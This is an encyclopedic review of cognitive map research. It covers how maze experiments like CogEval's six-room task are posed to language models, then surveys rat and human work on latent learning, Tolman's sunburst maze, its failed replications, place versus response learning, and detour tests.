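# Cognitive map tests for language models adapted from animal and human navigation experiments

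## Cognitive maps and the logic of testing for them

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items connect, which can be used to answer questions about routes its owner has never taken. The American psychologist Edward Tolman named the idea in 1948, after years of experiments in which rats seemed to know more about a maze than the turns that had brought them to food. Psychologists have since looked for these maps in people and many other animals. From 2023 onwards, researchers have also rewritten the old experiments as text and run them on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a program trained to predict words builds anything similar. Nearly all of these experiments rest on the same reasoning, which a very small maze can illustrate.

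### A maze with six rooms

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) described a maze to language models in a few plain English sentences and asked which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money. The lobby has two doors. One opens into room 1, which leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. The other opens into room 2, which leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where the chest holds 50 dollars, so the correct answer is room 2.

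The vocabulary for mazes like this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn from reward. The lobby and each room are states. A transition is a possible move from one state to another, such as from room 1 to room 3. The reward is the value found in a state, which is 10 dollars in room 5, 50 dollars in room 6 and nothing elsewhere. A policy is a rule that fixes which move to make in each state. Since only the lobby offers a choice, there are two policies here, "enter room 1" and "enter room 2". A route is a particular sequence of moves, and the graph is the whole set of states and transitions, in this case seven states and six transitions.

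Behrens, Muller and colleagues, in *What is a cognitive map?*, give the standard formula for how good a state is under a policy π:

V(s) = E[ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the actions the policy might select. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the six-room maze, every door leads to one place with certainty, so the values are easy to calculate. With γ at 0.9, room 6 is worth 50, room 4 is worth 45 and room 2 is worth 40.5. On the other branch, room 5 is worth 10, room 3 is worth 9 and room 1 is worth 8.1.

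An agent that kept only those last two results, 40.5 for room 2 and 8.1 for room 1, would still choose correctly in the lobby, even if it forgot which room leads to which and where the money is. An observer could distinguish it from an agent that remembered these facts only after something in the maze changed.

### Three things the phrase covers

Researchers have not agreed on what a cognitive map is. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, found the term used for a wide variety of spatial concepts, with two main definitions. The first is a powerful memory of landmarks that makes new shortcuts possible. The second, which is much easier to satisfy, is any representation of space that an animal has. Even Tolman's own meaning is disputed. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychologists distorted his 1948 article by reading their own theories into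 it. For the experiments on language models, it helps to distinguish three meanings and compare each with the simpler alternative of a memorised route.

A memorised route is a list of places and what to do at each: in the lobby take the second door, then go straight on, then straight on again. It leads to the 50 dollars every time, but it doesn't help a subject (a rat, a person or a model) that starts somewhere off the route or finds one of its doors locked.

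The simplest kind of map is a graph map, a stored set of links. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, call it a cognitive graph and reserve "cognitive map" for something stronger. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, compare it to a subway map, which shows connections but not true geography. Suppose a builder adds a door between rooms 3 and 4 and locks the one between rooms 2 and 4. A subject with a graph map can still reach the 50 dollars through rooms 1, 3, 4 and 6, although it has never walked that path. A subject with two memorised routes has met every part of the path except the new door, but it stores those parts in two separate lists. Without the new door, the maze has so few connections that a graph map and two memorised routes would give much the same answers.

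A coordinate map stores positions. This is the stronger sense of "cognitive map" and, according to Peer and colleagues, the dominant one among neuroscientists since the late 1970s. Suppose the two branches of the maze run north side by side, ten metres apart. Rooms 5 and 6 are then ten metres apart, but walking between them takes six moves, back through the lobby. A subject with a coordinate map could stand in room 5, point through the wall at room 6 and say how far away it is, while a subject with a graph map could report only the six moves. The text that Momennejad and colleagues gave their models contains no distances or compass directions, so a model could not get a coordinate map from it without making up a layout, and success on that prompt is evidence for a graph map at most.

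Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, describe an intermediate possibility, a labelled graph in which each link carries a rough distance and each junction a rough angle. These distances and angles need not fit together into one consistent layout. A subject can add up the labels along a path to work out an approximate shortcut without having a coordinate map.

This makes it hard to tell from behaviour which of the two kinds of map even a person is using. Warren and colleagues built a virtual hedge maze with two invisible wormholes, which moved and turned walkers without their noticing. When the walls vanished and the walkers had to head straight for a remembered object, their headings shifted towards the wormholes. Warren's group took this as proof of a labelled graph, since no true plan of the maze would produce it. Baumann and Mallot then fitted a distorted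 coordinate map to the same data, and it predicted the headings equally well.

In the third meaning, used by Behrens and colleagues, a cognitive map is any systematic organisation of knowledge, spatial or not. They read Tolman as having meant this from the start. If the rooms of the maze were replaced by people, and "leads to" by "is a friend of", the graph would be the same. *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (Garvert, Dolan and Behrens, 2017) provides some evidence from brain imaging for this broad use. It reconstructed a map-like arrangement of objects whose relations to one another had nothing to do with place, using signals from the region that also encodes an animal's position as it moves.

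Knowledge of this sort can also carry over from one problem to the next. Behrens and colleagues cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose monkeys got faster at each new choice between two objects because they had learned something general, such as that when one object hides no food, the other does. Similarly, in the maze, a subject that had been through dozens of two-branch buildings, each with one rich chest and one poor one, could enter a new building, find 10 dollars at the end of one branch and go straight to the other. It could not infer this from a memorised route or from a graph map of any single building.

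### Changing one thing

In the six-room maze, picking room 2 is very little evidence that a subject has a map, since stored values or a memorised route would lead it there too. Experimenters therefore change something and observe the subject's next choice.

Momennejad and colleagues did this in several ways. In one follow-up, the subject is placed in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars in the chest. It is then placed in room 4, walks on to room 6 and finds the same 50 dollars as before. Back in the lobby, it should now choose room 1, which requires combining an old fact (room 1 leads to room 3) with a new one (room 3 leads to 100 dollars). In another follow-up, the money stays where it was but the doors change, so that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The correct choice is again room 1. A subject relying on its old values would choose room 2 both times.

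Dropping the subject into the middle of the maze matters because a subject that walked in from the lobby would have experienced room 1 followed by 100 dollars, and habit alone could explain its next choice. Human versions include the same precaution. In the task in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with the rewards or the last pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures, which they have not seen since the change.

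The reasoning behind all such tests comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The subject has experienced the parts of a structure, and has never practised the choice that the test will call for.
2. The experimenter changes one element, leaves the rest alone, and lets the subject find out about the change.
3. The experimenter records the subject's first choice afterwards, before any new reward or failure can teach it a new habit.
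4. Nothing simpler than a stored representation of the structure would have produced the right choice.

Therefore a subject that chooses correctly has stored the structure.

Careful design can secure the first three premises. The fourth, that nothing simpler would do, is the most open to doubt because it covers every alternative explanation, including those nobody has thought of yet. Many alternatives are already known for animals. A rat may walk towards a lamp near the food. It may track how far and in which direction it has gone, which is called path integration. *Animal navigation without mental representation* suggests that desert ants could do this by counting steps. Or the supposedly new path may not be new to the animal. Bennett reviewed the shortcut experiments with these alternatives in mind and concluded that none had conclusively shown a cognitive map in the stronger of his two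 senses. The record has not improved much since. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, counted 47 experiments with Tolman's best-known shortcut maze and found above-chance use of the shortcut in 17% of them.

Some researchers have turned the known alternative explanations into a checklist. *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* requires that the animal take the new route on a single trial, that earlier rewards do not explain the choice, that no cue the animal has learned to pair with the goal is present, and that path integration could not explain the choice either. A test that meets all these conditions is much better than one that does not, but the fourth premise still goes beyond any such list.

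A text prompt removes the classic confounds, such as lamps and smells, but introduces others. In both follow-ups above, the right answer moves from room 2 to room 1, so a subject that switched its answer after any change would get full marks. One remedy is to add a change that should make no difference, such as raising the amount in the poorer chest from 10 dollars to 20. The room numbers are also a clue, since one branch is all odd and the other all even. A subject that matched odd with odd would pass the test with the 100 dollars without following any doors, though it would fail when the doors changed. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that consecutive numbering might help the models, and they also ran their tests with unordered rooms, people and objects.

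A subtler alternative is to store predictions. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an agent that stores, for each state, how much time it expects to spend in every later state. Its predictions for room 1 include ending in room 5, so it adapts at once to the 100 dollars without storing the links in between. Whether this counts as a map depends partly on how "map" is defined.

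Failing a test for a cognitive map also does not show that the subject lacks one. A subject that picks the wrong room may have a good map but use it badly. Momennejad and colleagues treat representing a task's structure and planning over it as separate abilities, and a wrong answer does not reveal which of them failed.

### How a language model takes such a test

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the text a user supplies is called the prompt. The computation depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of writing. The weights then stay fixed during the experiments described here, so any answer a model works out about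 the six-room maze involves no further training.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes what happens to a prompt inside a transformer, the design that most current language models use. The model splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. These changing vectors are the model's internal activity. Within each layer, attention lets the vector at one position draw on information from earlier positions. Every position produces keys, which determine whether a later position draws on it, and values, which are the information passed on. When the model reaches the question about the lobby, attention can bring in what earlier layers computed at "room 6" and "50 dollars".

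To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. For this reason, Momennejad and colleagues collected 30 responses per condition from the models they could query automatically. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Those tokens become part of the text, so later computation can use them as it uses the prompt.

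A model can therefore hold a structure in weights or in context. Information is in weights if training stored it in the parameters, as might be true of the street plan of a famous city. It is in context if the model reads it in its prompt, as with the six-room maze. For a maze in context, the fourth premise faces an alternative that does not arise with a rat. The rat at the choice point has only what it stored on earlier runs, whereas the model still has access to every sentence about every door. If the model is allowed to write a chain of thought, it can start from "room 1 leads to room 3", look up where room 3 leads now, and continue to the money one stated link at a time. Qin and colleagues note that building a map and using one are then hard to separate, since each sentence of reasoning can add to the representation that the next one draws on.

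## Latent learning in rats

To show that a rat has a cognitive map, researchers must first show that it learns on runs that bring no reward. This was not obvious in the 1920s. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect held that only satisfying rewards strengthen a habit, which would mean that a rat wandering through an empty maze learns nothing. The American psychologist Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 and found what he called latent learning, which serves no present goal and shows in behaviour only when the animal later has a goal that requires it.

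### The experiments of Blodgett and of Tolman and Honzik

Blodgett's maze had six T-shaped junctions in a row. At each junction, one arm led towards a goal box and the other was a blind alley. Doors closed behind the rats so that they could not turn back. Each hungry rat ran the maze once a day, and Blodgett counted the blind alleys it entered. One group found food (wet mash) in the goal box from the first day. For another group, the box stayed empty until the seventh day. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of the literature, reports that on that day these rats were still entering as many blind alleys as on their first. After they found food, their errors fell abruptly, and they almost immediately did as well as the rats that had found food from the start. A third group, which first found food on the third day, improved just as suddenly.

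Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with fourteen junctions and again one run a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* gives their labels for three groups of rats: HR (hungry and rewarded), HNR (hungry and not rewarded) and HNR-R (hungry and not rewarded until day 11). Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure drawn from their data, shows the rats' errors over 17 days. The HR rats improved steadily, while the HNR rats improved only slightly. The HNR-R rats' errors dropped to the level of the HR group on day 12 rather than day 11, because they did not discover the food until the end of their run on day 11.

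Tolman thought that the rats had been learning the maze all along, and that the food only gave them a reason to use what they knew.

### What the theory of Hull and Spence predicted

The main opponents were Clark Hull at Yale and his follower Kenneth Spence. Hull wanted psychology to rank with the physical sciences. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir of the period, Hull explained learning through quantities such as habit strength (the bond between a stimulus and a response), drive and incentive. He tied each to observable events and hoped to calculate the exact probability of every response on every trial. He also kept a version of Thorndike's law, in which a habit strengthens only when a reward reduces a need such as hunger.

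On this theory, ten runs to an empty box strengthen no habits, so learning should begin with the food on day 11. The rats should then make about as many errors on day 12 as the HR rats made on day 2, after their first meal in the maze. Instead, they made about as many as the HR rats made on day 12.

The result was also a problem for Edwin Guthrie's quite different theory. He thought that reward helps learning only by removing the animal from the situation, so that its last response there stays attached to that situation. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) points out that on this view the unfed rats should apparently have done as well as the fed ones from the start, since both groups left every junction by the correct arm. A satisfactory theory therefore had to allow for learning without food and explain why food affected the rats' running so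 much.

In the autobiography that Ritchie (1964) reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman*, Tolman called Blodgett's studies the original crucial experiments for the view that learning is cognitive. He agreed that motivation matters to learning, but he could not accept a mechanism in which a pleasantness arrives after the response is over, "as from a squirt gun", and somehow strengthens the connections that were active last. In his own account, a rat acquires expectations about what leads to what.

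Hull changed his theory. Croake credits the latent learning results with leading him to add a factor for incentive, K, which depends on the reward the animal has come to expect. In simplified form, the tendency to make a response became

E = H × D × K

where H is habit strength, D is drive and K is incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ten unfed runs H is 0.30 for the correct turn at some junction and 0.20 for the blind alley, and that D is 1. With an empty goal box K might be 0.1, which gives tendencies of 0.03 and 0.02. When food appears K jumps to 1, and the tendencies become 0.30 and 0.20. Hull assumed that these tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so a gap of 0.01 leaves the rat making many errors and a gap of 0.10 leaves it making few. The errors fall overnight, although the habits have hardly changed.

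Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed a similar account, in which the first meal attaches a drive for food to the sights and smells of the maze, and this drive multiplies the strength of existing habits. Both accounts work only if the rats' habits of turning correctly were already somewhat stronger than their habits of turning wrongly before any food appeared. Under strict reinforcement theory, that difference requires some reward during the unfed phase.

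### Rats that were not hungry, and rats that were thirsty

In 1940, Spence and his colleague Ronald Lippitt tested latent learning by putting rewards in plain view of rats that had no use for them. Their Y-shaped maze had food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other, and the rats had already eaten and drunk their fill. Spence and Lippitt then made each rat either hungry or thirsty, choosing the need that conflicted with the side it had preferred in training. Significantly more rats than chance would predict took the correct arm. The result supported Tolman even though it came from Spence's own laboratory, but the support was limited because the rats failed to switch sides when the experimenters switched the need again the next day.

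Meehl and MacCorquodale got a clearer result in 1948, using 40 training runs and a T-maze with an extra turn at the end of each arm. When their rats' needs changed, the rats chose the arm that matched the new need. Two other attempts failed. Croake attributes Howard Kendler's failure to using only 12 rats, and Irving Maltzman's to putting a companion rat beyond each end box, which may have interested rats that weren't hungry more than food did.

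In 1946 Spence and Lippitt reported a harder test. They trained thirsty rats in a Y-maze with water in one arm and food in the other, then tested them when they were hungry. The rats kept running to the water. Taken at face value, this suggests that the thirsty rats had learned nothing about where the food was, although they had been to it.

Edward Walker's 1951 experiment weakens that interpretation. He trained thirsty rats with food on one side and water on the other until 95% of their choices went to the water. He then removed the water for seven days, while keeping the rats thirsty, until their choices were evenly split. When he made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more than half the time. So the rats in the 1946 study may have known where the food was, but their habit of running to water may have been too strong for this to show. Richard Christie found that rats trained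 while hungry could find water when they became thirsty, but rats trained while thirsty could not find food when they became hungry, unless he had let them explore beforehand and accustomed them to both kinds of deprivation.

Tolman himself responded to the failures by suggesting that a rat may first have to learn to tell hunger from thirst, which would help explain why two attempts to repeat Blodgett's experiment with dry food instead of wet mash did not succeed. In 1952 he also objected that the one-way doors in many of the thirst experiments frustrated the animals and disrupted normal learning. These replies are plausible, but he made them after the results were in, and adding a new condition after each failure makes a theory harder to refute.

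### Counting the studies

In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite published a critical review of this work, with 76 references, and sorted the experiments into four designs. Croake later listed the positive and negative studies under the same four headings. The table below counts the entries in those lists.

| Design | What the rats did before the test | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reward | Ran the maze repeatedly with little or no food in it | 6 | 2 |
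| Free exploration | Wandered through the maze before any reward appeared | 9 | 2 |
| Sated rats | Ran past food or water they did not need | 6 | 2 |
| Irrelevant reward | Ran under one strong need past a reward for another | 6 | 11 |

The rows total 27 positive and 17 negative entries, with most of the negative ones in the last row. There is some reason to doubt these totals. Croake lists a 1946 study by Harry Karn and J. M. Porter as positive although he says its result was not statistically significant, and he lists Walker's 1951 paper as both positive and negative. He also looks for flaws mainly in the negative studies. A simple count gives a study with 12 rats the same weight as one with 80. Still, the results in the first three rows would be hard to attribute to chance, and Croake concludes that latent learning is real.

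### Whether the unfed phase was free of reward

A run can be rewarding even when the goal box is empty. In Blodgett's design, the experimenter took the rat from the goal box back to its home cage, where it would eat later. Croake raises this problem for one of Spence's later experiments. If leaving the maze is a relief, the end box is the last place the rat sees before that relief. Such a small reward would strengthen the correct turns a little on every run. Hull's theory can account for Blodgett's curves with just this reward and a low K.

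Philip Jensen argues that Blodgett's design has no proper control, because the rats that find food from the first day differ from the others in hunger and handling as well as in food. Free-exploration experiments are easier to control, since the comparison rats can spend the same hours in another enclosure. In 1931 George Haney gave rats 72 hours in a maze over four nights and fed them in their cages by day, while a second group spent its nights in a rectangular corridor with no blind alleys. When both groups later ran the maze for food, the rats that had explored it made half as many errors at first.

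Claude Buxton's 1940 experiment controlled for the effect of removal from the maze. His rats spent three nights in a maze with twelve junctions, and he varied where he put them in and took them out so that the future goal box had no special connection with leaving. He then made each rat hungry, placed it in the goal box, let it take a few bites of food and carried it to the start. The rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the food. The bites could not have rewarded a run through the maze either, because Buxton had carried the rats to the goal box by hand.

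Handling is harder to rule out as an explanation. Karn and Porter compared rats that they had only handled with rats that had also explored the maze. The rats that had explored seemed to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Curiosity is a more general problem, because a theorist can always say that a new corridor is rewarding in itself, which would mean that no exploration experiment is free of reward. But curiosity alone does not explain why the correct turns should become stronger, because a blind alley is as new to the rat as the correct path.

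In 1951 MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days without food or water. When the rats were then started from the entrance, they already tended to avoid the blind alleys, even though the goal box held no reward. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping the dead ends had been the reward. According to Philip Jensen, Reynolds also found performance improving before any food appeared in a repetition of Blodgett's study, and rats can learn to avoid the blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes. If so, some of the learning Blodgett called latent was already visible in the rats' behavior before they found food.

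### Whether a drop in errors requires a map

We can infer a stored structure from a correct choice only if the subject has never practised that choice. Blodgett's rats had practised the correct choices every day, because doors closed behind them and they had to walk the whole correct path on each run. After the food appeared, they walked the same path with fewer wrong turns. Either a memorised route or a dislike of dead ends would be enough to explain this.

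Philip Jensen tested the second possibility with a maze of hexagons that he could block or leave open. Following his supervisor, M. Ray Denny, he theorized that rats tire of the stimuli in a blind alley while it confines them and so come to avoid it. In his first study, with 21 rats, the maze had blind alleys both during six hours of exploration and afterwards, and the rats that had explored it did significantly better than the controls once food appeared. In the second, also with 21 rats, the exploring rats saw only the correct path, and they did no better than the controls when he later opened the blind alleys. In the third, the maze had many possible routes to the food and no blind alleys at any stage, and exploration again gave no advantage.

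The third result is the biggest problem for Tolman, because a rat with a map of the open maze should have been able to take a short route to the food. It suggests that improvement in a maze full of blind alleys may be largely a matter of learning to avoid them, although a null result from a single thesis cannot show that the rats had learned nothing.

Some experiments in simpler mazes are better evidence for Tolman, since these mazes had no blind alleys to avoid. In 1949 John Seward let rats explore a T-maze with two different end boxes for 30 minutes a day over three days. On the fourth day, after a last short exploration and a wait, he placed each rat in one of the boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most of the rats chose the arm that led to that box, while rats that had not explored the maze chose at random. Tolman and Henry Gleitman used electric shock to test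 whether rats would avoid a box. Their rats first found food nine times in each end box, so both turns had been rewarded equally. The experimenters then took the boxes to another room and gave each rat food in one and a shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the box where they had received the shock.

These rats had never turned left and then received a shock. They had to combine what they knew about the maze (this arm leads to that box) with what they had learned elsewhere (that box is dangerous). A habit of turning one way cannot do this by itself, but two associations can, one between the arm and the box and another between the box and the shock. Seward himself preferred a stimulus-response explanation of roughly this kind. A graph map consists of stored links like the one between the arm and the box. But with only one link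 on each side, the rat has no route to work out, and it could produce this result without knowing how the two boxes lie relative to each other.

The learning was also easily disrupted. When Seward repeated the experiment with only the cues inside the maze, or only those outside it, his rats' performance fell to chance. He concluded that they needed both.

Textbooks have generally claimed more than this. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks from 1948 to 2004. The errors he found included the claims that latent learning proves beyond doubt that reinforcement is unnecessary, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation. In another caption for *Latent Learning*, Macmillan concludes in a single sentence from the drop in errors on day 12 that the rats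 had learned a cognitive map. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, adds that psychologists have no accepted criteria for deciding which behaviour counts as cognitive, which makes it easy to draw such a conclusion.

The contrast between maps and behaviourism would have surprised Tolman, who wrote in his autobiography that "today we are practically all behaviorists". Ritchie explains in a note that when Tolman said a rat had purposes and knowledge, he meant that it was disposed to behave in certain ways, and he left open what was going on inside the animal. Delmore also rejects the common view that Tolman gave up behaviourism in his 1948 article.

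Latent learning is good evidence that rats learn about a maze without any obvious reward, and weaker evidence that they learn without any reward at all. Neither conclusion shows that rats form a cognitive map, because a rat can also learn a single route without reward. To test for a map, the experimenter has to make the rat choose a path it has never walked, as Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish did in 1946 with the sunburst maze.

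## Shortcuts, detours and place learning in rats and humans

A shortcut is a new, shorter path to a known goal, and a detour is another path an animal takes when its usual one is blocked. A rat that has learned only a sequence of turns should need trial and error to find either, so psychologists have used both as tests for a cognitive map.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) ran the most famous shortcut experiment partly to clarify Tolman's long-held claim that a trained rat "expects" food at a certain place. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, they admitted that in his earlier writing this meant little more than that a hungry rat will run down a path it knows, which any stimulus-response theorist would also accept. They therefore redefined the term so that a rat expects food at a place if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one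 that points directly at that place. They then tested whether any rats do this.

### The sunburst maze

The rats started on a short runway that led onto a round table three feet across. On the far side of the table, a walled alley opened onto a narrow raised path, which turned left, then right, then right again into a straight five-foot run to the food. A 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the food box shone back along this last stretch and was the only light in the room. By the end of the fourth day, each of the 56 rats had run the whole route five times.

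On the fifth day, the experimenters removed everything beyond the alley, including the food box, and blocked the alley's end. They set up 18 new paths radiating from the table. Twelve were six feet long and spaced ten degrees apart, from due right to a little left of the old path. The other six, further to the left, were only two feet long because the room was too small for longer ones. The experimenters recorded the long path that each rat ran to the end. Three rats chose no path within six minutes, and the other 53 chose as follows.

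| Path | Position | Rats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Straight towards the food's old place | 19 | 4.4 |
| 5 and 7 | On either side of path 6 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 9 and 10 | Closest to the trained path | 5 | 8.8 |
| 1 | Furthest to the right | 9 | 4.4 |
| The other six | Between and beyond these | 15 | 26.5 |

Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been, and 36% of the rats took it. Tolman and colleagues thought the extra rats on path 1 might be an artefact, since path 1 was the last path on that side. Four of the nine rats on path 1 had already run down one of the short paths on the left, but those runs did not count.

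Every rat went into the old alley first. No rat settled on a path in under 85 seconds, and the average was three and a half minutes, during which the rats circled the table and tried the beginnings of several paths. Because the recorded choice came after this exploration, it is hard to say what the rats knew when they first found the alley blocked.

The lamp was a more obvious problem, because a rat that ran towards it would also have taken path 6. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats had met the light head-on in training but would have met it at an angle of 50 degrees on path 6. If that difference was too small to matter, then paths 5 and 7, with angles of 40 and 60 degrees, should have attracted plenty of rats too. This argument is reasonable, but they did not move the lamp away from the food, which would have been a much better answer. Their new definition did not help either, since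 a rat that runs towards a lamp beside the food takes the path that points at the food, and so counts as expecting food there.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 sunburst experiments and found a preference for the shortcut in only 17%. The animals favoured the paths right next to the old one in 32% of the experiments and showed no preference in 26%. In the rest, they preferred the outermost paths, paths placed in relation to a light, or paths with no distinguishing feature. None of the six studies published in the twenty years after the original found a preference for the shortcut. The first study to find one did so in a group of four blind rats. Even 17% may be an overestimate, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties between the shortcut and another path as preferences for the shortcut, and because failed replications are less likely to be published.

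The replications largely rule out the explanation that the animals were heading for the lamp, at least for rats. George Gentry and colleagues put both the food and a light on one side of a circular table and trained rats on a path that left from the opposite side. When that path was unavailable, most rats took a path next to it, directly away from both the light and the food. In other experiments, researchers moved the light between training and test, and the rats did not follow it.

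Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Participants who had no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the corridor that led most directly there. When a light marked the goal and the experimenters then moved the light, many participants went towards it, even if this took them away from the goal. Doner and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, found the same attraction to the light, and giving people the bodily sensations of walking and turning made little difference.

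The rats do not seem to have chosen neighbouring paths to get around the block and rejoin the old route. In most of these mazes, only one of the two neighbours would cross the old route, so rats with this plan should have preferred that one, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference. They suggest that many animals were repeating a learned movement, such as "leave the table heading north". The apparatus may also influence the choice, since untrained rats tend to choose the same paths when the old one is still in place.

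Nobody has explained why Tolman's own rats did so well. Duvelle and Grieves considered the rats' breed and sex, their earlier training in another maze, the scoring, smells on the paths and the possibility that the rats' home cages were on the goal side of the room. For nearly every factor tested since, at least one experiment reproduced it and the rats still did not take the shortcut.

An animal may have a map and still fail the test. The maze changes completely between training and test, which can frighten a rat or prompt it to explore. Wilson and Wilson also asked their participants to point towards the goal from the table, and the group that most often took the shortcut pointed no more accurately than the others. Participants drew reasonable plans of the maze whether or not they had found the shortcut. So some people apparently knew where the goal was but did not use that knowledge.

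### Place learning and response learning

A second experiment from Tolman's laboratory in 1946 tested more directly whether rats learn where the food is (place learning) or which turn to make (response learning). *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiment and the long debate that followed. Rats started sometimes from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same arm. If that was the west arm, a rat had to turn right when it started from the north and left when it started from the south. For the other group, the food moved so that the same turn was always correct. The rats whose food stayed in one place learned much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that orienting towards a goal is simpler and more primitive for a rat than learning a turn.

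Hugh Blodgett, who had run the first latent learning experiment, soon found the opposite with a colleague. In their version, the start and the food both stayed in place, so either kind of learning would work. The only landmark in an otherwise uniform room was a reflective disc. When they moved the disc to the other side for a test, most rats made the same turn as before. Later researchers dropped the single landmark, because running towards one object is hardly different from a stimulus-response habit. They furnished the room with many objects and started the rat from the opposite arm for the test. A rat that has learned the place then turns the other way to reach the correct arm, while one that repeats its usual turn ends up in the wrong arm.

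In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed a decade of conflicting results and argued that there was no general answer to whether rats learn places or responses. A rat uses whatever relevant cues it has, and relies more on the kind that gives it more information. Place learning is usually stronger in a room full of visible objects, and response learning in a bare room. The sunburst maze was in a dark room with one lamp, where later work would predict response learning.

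Practice also affects what rats do in the cross maze. They mostly go to the place after a little training but mostly repeat the turn after a lot. Tolman suggested something like this in 1948, when he listed too many repetitions among the causes of narrow maps that cover only a single route. Goodman notes some exceptions, such as mazes filled with water, where rats often start with no preference or with the turn and later shift to the place, perhaps because swimming is stressful and stress favours response learning.

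After the shift, a rat that repeats its old turn may still know where the food is. Place learning depends mainly on one brain region, the hippocampus, and response learning mainly on another, the dorsolateral striatum, and the two can go on in parallel. In *Place versus response learning revisited*, well-trained rats in a maze with radiating arms showed strong place learning and strong response learning when each was tested separately. A single choice at a junction therefore shows only which kind of learning controlled that choice.

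In several sunburst replications, the rats trained far longer than Tolman's did. Overtraining could therefore explain some of the failures, but not all, because Gentry's group and another team followed the original schedule closely and still found no evidence of shortcut-taking.

Place learning is also weaker evidence for a map than Tolman and his supporters implied. A rat can succeed from both starting arms by learning to go to the arm under the window, without knowing how any two places in the room relate to each other.

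### Detours and the claim of insight

Tolman and Honzik's 1930 detour experiment comes closer to testing knowledge of connections. Their maze had three paths from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 was longer and rejoined path 1 partway along, so the two shared the last stretch. Path 3 was the longest and avoided that stretch. The rats learned all three paths and came to prefer them in order from shortest to longest. When path 1 was blocked near its start, they backed up and took path 2.

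In the test, Tolman and Honzik put the block on the shared stretch instead. A rat with a fixed order of preference should run into the block, go back and try path 2, which leads to the same block. Most rats took path 3. Tolman and Honzik called this insight, because the rats acted as if they understood that one block had closed two paths.

The rats needed to know much less for this detour than for the sunburst shortcut. They had walked every path, so a graph map recording that paths 1 and 2 lead to the shared stretch and path 3 does not was enough. A coordinate map would add nothing. An associative account is also possible, in which the block makes the shared stretch unattractive and this spreads to any path that leads there, including path 2. But even that account requires the rat to have stored the link between path 2 and the shared stretch, so the two accounts differ less than the word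 "insight" suggests. Duvelle and Grieves mention that the experiment's methods have also been criticized.

### Three simpler explanations of a shortcut

Bennett's review, *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, lists three ways an animal could take an apparently new shortcut without a map in Tolman's sense. The animal may have taken the path before. It may recognise familiar landmarks from a new angle and head for them. Or it may be using path integration, a running record of its own distances and turns.

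An animal that seems to take a new shortcut may have used the path before. This is very hard to rule out in wild animals, because someone would have to have watched the animal all its life. Earlier experience of the path also matters a great deal in the laboratory. Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, trained eight rats for 110 trials to walk through a series of four square boxes joined by alleys. They then blocked the route and opened three new ones, one of which led directly to the food. The rats did not prefer the direct route. More training, on platforms each visible from the one before, did not help. In a last experiment, some of 11 new rats took a shortcut, but only those that had explored it beforehand without reward. These rats had learned about the path latently and used it when it became useful, but they had not inferred a path they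 had never seen.

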